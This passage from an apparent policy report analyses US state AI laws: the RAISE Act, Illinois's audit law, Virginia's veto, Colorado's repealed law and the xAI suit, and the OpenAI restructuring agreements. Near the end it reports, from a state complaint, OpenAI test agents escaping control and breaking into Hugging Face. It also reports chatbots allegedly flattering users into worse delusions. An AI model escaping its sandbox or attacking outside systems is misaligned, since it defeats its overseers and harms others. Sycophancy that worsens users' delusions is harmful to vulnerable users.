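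Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the law, the new office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, receives the reports and writes the rules. Only James can sue for the larger penalties, and the office can choose which reports to pass to her. If it is slow to share them, her unit will have to rely on tips and news stories, as California's attorney general did.

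The office may also send reports to other governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggested using a secure platform that financial regulators already share. The office has such channels from the start because it is part of a financial regulator, a placement that seemed odd at first.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

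The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on May 27, 2026. The vote was 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, and Pritzker had promised to sign the bill within days, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a software vendor's commentary. He signed it on July 6. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits, and legislators in California and New York had each removed an audit requirement from a later bill.

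Republicans raised little opposition. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) summarized the law without criticizing it. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the bill in the Senate, said it put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs."

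Most of the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from the earlier California and New York laws. It uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident, and has similar whistleblower protections. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the penalties of $1 million and $3 million, and the registration system from New York. Individuals cannot sue under the act, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so it does not shield developers from liability.

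#### How the audit works

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that first qualifies as large after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days to hire one. The duty to have a safety framework starts the same day, so the first auditors will have a very short period of compliance to examine. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection start a year earlier, on January 1, 2027.

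The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's provisions on frameworks, public reports on models, summaries of internal risks and honest statements. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

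The company has to provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including the full text of documents it published with redactions. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for material that would help someone steal a model, but a company could also use them to slow an unwelcome audit. Even so, an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see the evidence, a right that METR and Redwood Research did not have when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

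The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the company has "substantially complied." The report must describe any important failures, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks to see the report itself, the company may still redact it. The first New York draft had a similarly worded audit clause but would have given the attorney general the full report.

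A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An unfavorable report carries no penalty of its own. But if the auditor finds that a company has broken its own framework, that breach is a separate violation, and the attorney general will already have much of the evidence.

#### What an audit would and would not catch

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing loss-of-control assessments illustrates what the audit could add. SB 53 does not require anyone independent to settle that dispute, while an auditor in Illinois would have to examine the internal records and publish a signed answer.

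A company whose framework promised very little could pass the audit even if its model was dangerous. Illinois, which has the strictest audit rule in the country, made this more likely by using California's looser word "approaches" for frameworks instead of requiring detail, as New York does.

The audit mostly doesn't cover incident reports, because they are in a different part of the act. The auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents. A company that followed a reasonable procedure but wrongly decided an event was not reportable could still pass.

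Developers will also choose and pay their own auditors. The ban on conditional fees does not stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year, the same pressure Saurous described to California's senators. Illinois has no licensing system to counter that pressure. However, California's rules for certifying assessors are due in 2027, and Illinois developers could hire assessors certified there if enough organizations have qualified by then.

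### Two governors and their bills

Hochul and Pritzker both wanted their states' laws to fit with those elsewhere, and both blamed the federal government for the lack of national rules. Pritzker said at the signing that the state could set "thoughtful guardrails in ways that benefit both industry and the public," the Springfield Business Journal reported. Hochul used her position to remove duties that no other state imposed, while Pritzker accepted one such duty, the audit requirement.

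Pritzker took less political risk by signing the Illinois bill than Hochul would have taken by signing the RAISE Act as it stood. The RAISE Act reached Hochul with almost every important provision different from California's law. Illinois legislators had already matched their bill to California's law before it reached Pritzker, so he could add an audit without asking companies to learn a new set of definitions. They had also passed the bill with no votes against it in the House and postponed the audit until 2028.

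Illinois also benefited from Hochul's negotiations, which produced the shorter deadline, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the registration system. Illinois copied these provisions with few changes. Although Hochul weakened New York's bill, she unintentionally helped produce the text that Illinois made stronger.

Lawyers disagree about how similar the state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described an "emerging patchwork", while DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. The second description fits the texts better, since the audit is the only large new duty in Illinois. But the three laws also share the same narrow definition of an incident. Illinois would have to pass another law to widen it. New York's new office could try to require reports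 of near misses by regulation, using a power that the sponsors won by giving up much of their original bill.

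## Virginia and Colorado: a veto, a reluctant signature and a lawsuit

Virginia's HB 2094 and Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similar, not frontier models as such. They could have applied to a small company's program for ranking job applicants but not to a frontier model that only wrote software. The bills regulated AI by how people use it, as Newsom said he wanted when he vetoed SB 1047, but both states' governors thought they went too far. Glenn Youngkin, Virginia's Republican governor, vetoed his state's bill in 2025. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed his in 2024 but asked for changes, and legislators replaced the law before it took effect. By then the Justice Department had challenged it in court, which made the law a test of how far states can regulate AI.

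### What Virginia's bill required

The Virginia legislature passed HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, on February 20, 2025, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025). A developer makes an AI system, and a deployer uses it, such as a bank that buys software to score loan applicants. The bill aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age.

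Virginia's vetoed bill would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of systems used for important decisions in areas such as education, employment and financial services (Andrews, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, 2025). It would also have imposed duties on deployers. The bill would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, and let the attorney general seek civil penalties (Steptoe, *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed*, 2025).

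Business groups opposed the bill as a threat to innovation. Some consumer advocates opposed it too, because they thought its exemptions would leave it almost useless. One of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), headlined its report *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (EPIC, 2025).

### Youngkin's reasons for the veto

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, 2025. The *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025) argued that existing laws already protected consumers, that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that the bill would burden small firms without large legal departments. Youngkin also expected it to cost Virginia jobs and investment.

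Existing law covers much of what worried the bill's sponsors. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. But applicants who don't know that a program ranked them are unlikely to suspect that it discriminated, and existing discrimination law did not require the developer to tell the employer about the program's known flaws. Youngkin also cited his Executive Order 30, which set safeguards for AI in the state's executive branch but did not protect people turned down by private banks.

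His complaint about rigidity was weaker. Andrews noted that deployers could have met some of their duties by following recognized industry frameworks, which standards bodies can revise without waiting for the legislature.

Youngkin's best argument was the burden on small firms, because the bill had no revenue threshold or small-business exemption, as Davis Polk pointed out. The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million. Youngkin did not use that figure in his message, and a statewide total is little guide to what any one startup would have paid.

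Youngkin could have proposed an exemption for small firms instead of vetoing HB 2094. A Virginia governor can return a bill with proposed amendments, and he did so that year with another bill on AI tools, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025). Those amendments clarified the role of a human decision-maker and struck a clause about legal challenges to the tools. He proposed none for HB 2094, which suggests that he objected to the whole approach and not only to its effect on small firms.

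The day before the bill passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked Youngkin to veto it. The Chamber argued that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly studied the effect on smaller businesses. Youngkin made similar arguments, though as a Republican who had campaigned on growth, he probably would have made them anyway. Democrats held both chambers by only a seat or two, far short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, so the bill failed.

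### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Colorado legislators had passed a stricter bill a year earlier. SB 24-205 required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to disclose information about those systems to regulators and the public, The Hill reported. Deployers had to adopt risk-management policies, review their systems every year, tell consumers when AI was making an important decision about them, and offer an appeal, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

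The Colorado Sun (2024) explained that the law applied regardless of intent. If a hiring program learned from a company's past choices to mark down women, the company could have broken the law even if nobody there knew, unless it had taken reasonable care to look for the pattern.

The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Trade groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, urged Polis to reject it.

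### Polis's signing letter

Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, "with reservations." In his letter to legislators he praised their aim of preventing discrimination but worried that the law would hold back a young industry. He urged companies and others to use the time before it took effect, then more than 20 months, to "fine tune the provisions," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

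His most specific objection was that the law regulated results, whereas discrimination laws, he wrote, generally prohibit intentional conduct. He asked legislators to reconsider this approach. He was only partly right about other laws. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, federal employment law has also covered practices that screen out far more people of one race without a good business reason, even if the employer meant no harm. Software has no intentions, so a rule against intentional discrimination would miss most of what the Colorado law was meant to cover.

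Polis also thought Washington should regulate AI. He feared that differing state rules would deter competition and hoped for a federal law that would override them, including the one he was signing. He later publicly supported a Republican proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. That proposal would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Newsom, by contrast, asked California to defer to federal standards only if they were at least as strict as SB 53.

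The letter told opponents that the governor would probably sign a weaker version, which gave them a reason to keep asking for one.

### Two years of delay

Legislators took two years to agree on what should change. In spring 2025 Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, introduced a bill to narrow it, then asked a committee to kill the bill when the two sides could not agree. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, also a Democrat, were among those who asked to delay the law's start to January 2027.

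In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on its agenda. Negotiators nearly agreed on a rewrite, but the deal collapsed over how to divide liability between developers and deployers. If a bank buys a biased scoring program, for example, the bank will blame the developer, who will blame how the bank used it. Legislators settled for delaying the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

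In March 2026, a working group that Polis had convened proposed changes to the law. Developers would be liable for discriminatory results when a deployer used the product as designed, and deployers would be liable if they modified it or used it in a way the developer had not intended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The group also wanted to drop many of the law's requirements and focus on transparency.

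Legislators then introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and the Senate passed it on May 7, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, about six weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect.

### What replaced the law

SB 26-189 repealed the 2024 law before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). It replaced that law with a narrower one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

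| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No such duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | Policies, impact assessments and annual reviews | Not required |
| Developers' disclosures | To regulators and the public | To the businesses that use the system |
| After an unfavorable decision | Appeal | Explanation, correction of wrong data and, in some cases, human review |
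| Start | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If a landlord rejects a tenant because a program gave her a low score, the landlord must already have posted a notice that it uses such a program, and it must explain the decision and the program's part in it in plain language within 30 days. If the program relied on someone else's eviction record, the tenant can have the record corrected, but she has no right to have the score itself corrected.

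She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it, look at the relevant evidence and not simply default to the program's output. But the landlord owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," and a landlord with thousands of applicants may say human review is not. The statute requires the attorney general to write rules clarifying these rights by January 1, 2027.

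The old law would have required the landlord to look for bias in the program before anyone complained. Under the new one, each tenant finds out only about her own case, and a single rejection rarely reveals a pattern. She also cannot sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Companies get a chance to fix a violation first. The bill as introduced gave them 60 days where a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of *SB26-189* (2026). Colorado is now fairly close to Youngkin's position that existing law should deal with discrimination, although it has added notices and explanations that he rejected.

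The replacement does not exempt small companies or nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC*. Legislators reduced the burden on small firms by cutting the paperwork for everyone.

Frontier developers can mostly avoid the law's requirements. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output for them. OpenAI could meet the usage policy condition with one sentence in its terms of service. If it sold a version of its model for screening job applicants, it would have to give employers documentation on the product's training data, known limits and proper use.

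### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, while the 2024 law was still due to start in June. It brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. The company argued that the law would force it to "embed the State's preferred views" in its products, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

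That First Amendment claim was stronger for some products than for others. Grok's answers about racial justice are much closer to protected speech than a credit score is, and the law was aimed at decisions like credit scoring. However, the law exempted chatbots only if their usage policies barred discriminatory or harmful content, so xAI could reasonably argue that Colorado was influencing what Grok could say. The 2026 replacement dropped that condition.

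The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24, four months after President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called the move the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. The judge let the department in the same day because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal-protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as important to the public. Weiser did not object.

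The Justice Department argued that the law violated equal protection because requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities pushed them to adjust their systems by race and sex. It argued that the law also violated equal protection by exempting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

The exemption was easier to challenge because it treated some discrimination as acceptable based on its purpose, but legislators could have deleted it and left the rest of the law intact. The argument about disparities would have had much broader effects, because it would also threaten the older rule from *Griggs*. A company can often reduce a disparity by dropping a factor, such as a zip code, that does little to predict whether a borrower will repay, but the argument depends on the assumption that the company can do so only by treating people differently according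 to race.

The department's case would be of little use against the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those laws do not regulate discrimination. xAI's other claims could matter more, because the three laws also make developers publish information and apply to companies based in other states.

#### How the case stands

No judge has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27, 2026, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case at both sides' request and barred Weiser from enforcing the law in the meantime (*Minute Order*, 2026). According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Weiser was already skeptical of the law, so he gave up little by agreeing.

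The order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, so it applies to SB 26-189. The new law can take effect on January 1, but Weiser cannot investigate or sue over violations that happen before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. The order protects every company, not just xAI. As written, it would also stop him from pursuing those violations later.

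xAI has 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to file that request. If he meets the January 1 deadline, the request will be due by January 29, 2027. The docket showed no ruling as of mid-November 2026.

Many businesses seem to have overlooked how much protection the court order gives them. At an October 26 hearing on the draft rules, trade groups asked for more time to comply, as Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and objected that a promise by Weiser's office to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. The court order is binding, but it could end within weeks if the judge rules quickly, or Weiser could ask the court to lift it if xAI drops the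 case.

xAI may well drop it. The new law has neither the duty of reasonable care nor the definition of algorithmic discrimination that the company and the Justice Department attacked. xAI would have to rewrite its complaint and show that the new law harms it, which would be difficult if Grok qualifies for the chatbot exemption.

The push to replace Colorado's law began before the lawsuit. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and his working group published its proposal more than three weeks before xAI sued. Legislators introduced the replacement four days after the order, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributed the effort partly to federal pressure. The lawsuit probably made it harder for supporters to hold out for a stricter law, because even if they won in the legislature, they might have lost in court.

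### How the signature differed from a veto

Through the end of 2026, no company had to comply with either bill, so Virginia's veto and Colorado's signature had the same effect on companies. Neither state produced evidence about whether these rules prevent discrimination or drive businesses away.

Polis's signature did change what would happen if legislators failed to agree. Opponents in Virginia had won with the veto and could stop negotiating. Colorado's 2024 law would have taken effect automatically, so companies that wanted to avoid it had to accept an alternative. As a result, Coloradans will get notices, explanations and a right to correct bad data, while Virginians got nothing from HB 2094. The signature sped up regulation compared with a veto, although Polis then spent two years slowing the law he had signed.

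Signing the bill also gave xAI and the Justice Department a law to sue over, which a veto would have prevented. Weiser's agreement to pause the case now delays enforcement of the milder replacement too. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out the 2024 statute even after its repeal.

Hochul handled similar doubts more effectively in New York by making legislators agree to her changes before she signed the RAISE Act. Polis signed first and asked for changes afterward, without a promise from anyone to make them. Businesses and consumer groups then spent two years arguing over the issues he had left unresolved.

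## The California and Delaware attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Unlike Polis, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the changes they wanted before consenting. In October 2025, they let OpenAI restructure only after it promised to leave its nonprofit in control and to keep profit out of safety decisions. They could do this without an AI statute because attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one.

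### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Shareholders can sue directors who waste a company's money, but a charity has no shareholders, so the law gives that job to the state. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity."

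California has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI operates and holds property in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Attorney General Rob Bonta signed with OpenAI, states that California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there.

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary. That control was itself a charitable asset, because a buyer will pay more for the power to run a company than for an ordinary stake in it. If the nonprofit's directors gave control away or sold it too cheaply, they would waste the charity's property. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen valued this control at $30 billion or more.

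### From the first plan to the agreements

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ran his own investigation and coordinated with her.

Opponents pressed both attorneys general to intervene. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In an open letter that month, *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees and academics asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

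By the time OpenAI replied, it had changed its plan. In May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" from herself and Bonta. They were not the only influence, since the petitions and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, added pressure for the same outcome. But unlike the petitioners, the two attorneys general could go to court on the charity's behalf.

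On September 5, 2025, after reports linking chatbots to several deaths, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about safety. They reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review," according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*. They also wrote that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. This argument took charity law well beyond its usual concern with money and property. They did not need a judge to accept it, because OpenAI wanted their consent to the restructuring.

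Some critics still wanted the attorneys general to block the restructuring. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Bonta's office completed its agreement with OpenAI on October 27, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either.

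### What OpenAI promised

California's agreement is a signed contract that neither side can end alone. Bonta can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, which could order OpenAI to keep its promises, but the contract sets no penalty for breaking them. His consent depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other legal rights. In Delaware, Jennings made similar commitments a condition of her decision and can sue as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries.

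Members of the public have no such rights under the agreement. A private person can sometimes sue in California's name, but only with the attorney general's permission. Bonta had refused Musk that permission, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

#### Control of the board

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. That stake is too small to outvote the other owners, but the foundation controls the company through special "Class N" shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors. It can also remove them, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell a large part of the business.

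The foundation enforces these rights itself by replacing directors or refusing approval. Bonta could sue if the company ignored the foundation. His case would be harder if the foundation never used its powers, because he would have to show that its directors had neglected their duty to the charity. The foundation's board may also decide to give up the Class N shares. That would almost certainly count as a change of control, so the foundation would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice, which would give him time to ask a court to stop it.

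#### The power to halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. SB 53 gives no one that power. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, and send Bonta a copy.

The committee could already halt releases before the agreement. The attorneys general kept that power with the foundation and made it harder to remove quietly by requiring OpenAI to tell Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority.

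It is less certain that the committee can halt an internal test, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agreement lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including" halting a release. OpenAI could argue that halting a release is the strongest measure available, and that the power to halt applies only to releases. The better reading is that the committee can also stop dangerous tests, because it oversees safety practices in developing models as well as deploying them.

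If OpenAI released a model against the committee's orders, Bonta would have a strong case for an injunction. But the agreement doesn't let him order a halt himself, and it doesn't set out when the committee must act.

#### The duty to put the mission first

When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. For example, if a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the directors may not weigh that danger against the revenue from an early release.

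The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the foundation could sue directors who broke it, or remove them. Bonta's position is weaker. OpenAI promised him that the certificate would contain the rule, so he could object if the company deleted it, but a single decision made for profit might not breach its agreement with him. It would also be hard to prove that a decision was made for profit, because a director who favored a quick release could say that delay would deprive humanity of the model's benefits.

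#### Notice and access

The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

Senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give his office "timely information about its operations." It would be easy to prove in court that OpenAI had missed a meeting or failed to give notice, but harder to prove that it had disclosed too little, because the agreement does not list what it must disclose. The agreement does not mention safety incidents.

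### Whether the foundation is independent enough

Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Jennings in effect replied by pointing to the structure she had secured, including the placement of the safety committee within the foundation. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that safety came first.

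Bonta and Jennings clearly strengthened oversight compared with OpenAI's first plan, but they mostly preserved the structure OpenAI already had and added a way for the states to monitor and enforce it. A better legal structure does not answer Weissman's objection, which is about whether the people in charge will act.

A year later, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the deal. So the same nine people help run the business and decide whether the foundation should overrule it. The agreement required only two directors to serve on the foundation's board alone. One is the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who must stay off the company's board but can attend its meetings. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The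 scorecard fairly called this the bare minimum. But without the requirement, OpenAI might not have added a second independent director.

The scorecard also cited doubts, first raised by the Not For Private Gain coalition, about whether a few part-time directors could oversee the safety of a company this large. The agreement sets no staffing level for the committee, although the scorecard said the agreement required the foundation to staff it properly. The company must provide, free of charge, whatever people and resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board decides if the company and the foundation disagree. The foundation could therefore demand a technical staff for the committee.

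### What happened in 2026

Bonta's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the foundation as a defendant, alongside the company it is supposed to supervise.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

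Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing him. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the state still had no reliable way to learn about incidents after a year of regular meetings, and the promise of "timely information" was too vague to help much.

Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, which are harms to rights the whole community shares. He could have brought either claim against a company that had never been a charity. He probably chose them partly because the Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while the 2025 agreement has no civil penalties. It is also easier to show that OpenAI misled the public than that the foundation's directors failed in their duty to humanity.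 Bonta can still enforce the agreement separately.

Jennings has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Attorneys general can usually issue such a subpoena under consumer law, so the investigation does not by itself mean she has invoked the 2025 commitments.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. The agreement does not require it to disclose whether the foundation's safety committee ordered a pause or the company's managers chose one. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the committee is using its powers, which is what they most need to know to judge the deal.

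### Developers that were never charities

Bonta and Jennings had legal authority over a charity's assets, and OpenAI wanted their consent to a valuable transaction. Other attorneys general will rarely have these advantages with an AI company.

The attorneys general cannot supervise most of OpenAI's competitors in the same way, because those companies have no charitable property to protect. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it was never a charity, and Delaware law leaves it to shareholders with large enough stakes to sue directors who neglect its public purpose. Founders of new AI companies can avoid this supervision by not starting them as nonprofits, and OpenAI's experience gives them a reason to.

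Alabama had no part in the 2025 agreements, but its attorney general, Steve Marshall, also subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office. A state could subpoena any developer whose conduct may have broken its laws.

An attorney general who finds a violation could seek terms like OpenAI's in a settlement, such as regular meetings with the state and a safety committee that can halt releases. OpenAI made its promises before the attack on Hugging Face because it wanted to restructure, but a developer that was never a charity has little reason to accept such terms until it is in legal trouble.

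## Attorneys general and harmful chatbots

Attorneys general can use consumer-protection law against AI developers that were never charities. They have mostly used it against companies whose chatbots, they allege, exploit children or encourage delusions, violence and suicide. By mid-October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and larger groups of attorneys general had sent warning letters or opened investigations.

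### What a state has to prove

Many states interpret their bans on unfair or deceptive practices much as the Federal Trade Commission interprets the federal ban. A company deceives customers if what it says or omits is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

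Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, but its own tests show that the chatbot sometimes explains methods of self-harm to them. To prove deception, an attorney general would compare the advertisement with the test results. Unlike many private plaintiffs, the state usually does not have to find a parent who relied on the advertisement. To prove unfairness, the state would argue that the answers injure people, that a teenager in crisis cannot reasonably avoid them, and that the company could block them with little harm to other users. The company would probably contest the last point, because a filter strict enough to catch every dangerous answer would also block some answers to parents asking about warning signs.

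Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) reports that New York recently widened its law to let the attorney general sue over unfair or abusive conduct, while private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. One test for abuse concerns a person's reasonable reliance on someone else to act in their interest, which could apply to a user who treats a chatbot as a therapist. The attorney general must protect businesses and nonprofits as well as individual consumers.

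Internal records make these claims much easier to prove, so an attorney general often starts by demanding them. In June 2026, news emerged that a coalition of states led by New York and California was investigating OpenAI. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed the company for documents on its advertising, user engagement, health data, treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. The engagement records could be the most revealing, because the state would have good evidence of both deception and unfairness if managers knew that flattery worsened some users' delusions but kept it because it made people use ChatGPT more. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

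No developer could obey an injunction that simply banned harmful answers, because none can guarantee what a model will write in every conversation. A judge would more likely order specific measures, such as age checks or clearer warnings. A settlement can require the same measures without a trial. States have already used this approach against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Meta settled in August 2026, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the approach won $942 million from the company.

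### The joint letters of 2025

On August 25, 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and two territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Leaked Meta documents had just shown that the company allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children." In the letter, published by NAAG (2025), the attorneys general told companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent" and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They did not ask for any particular test or report, and NAAG noted that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

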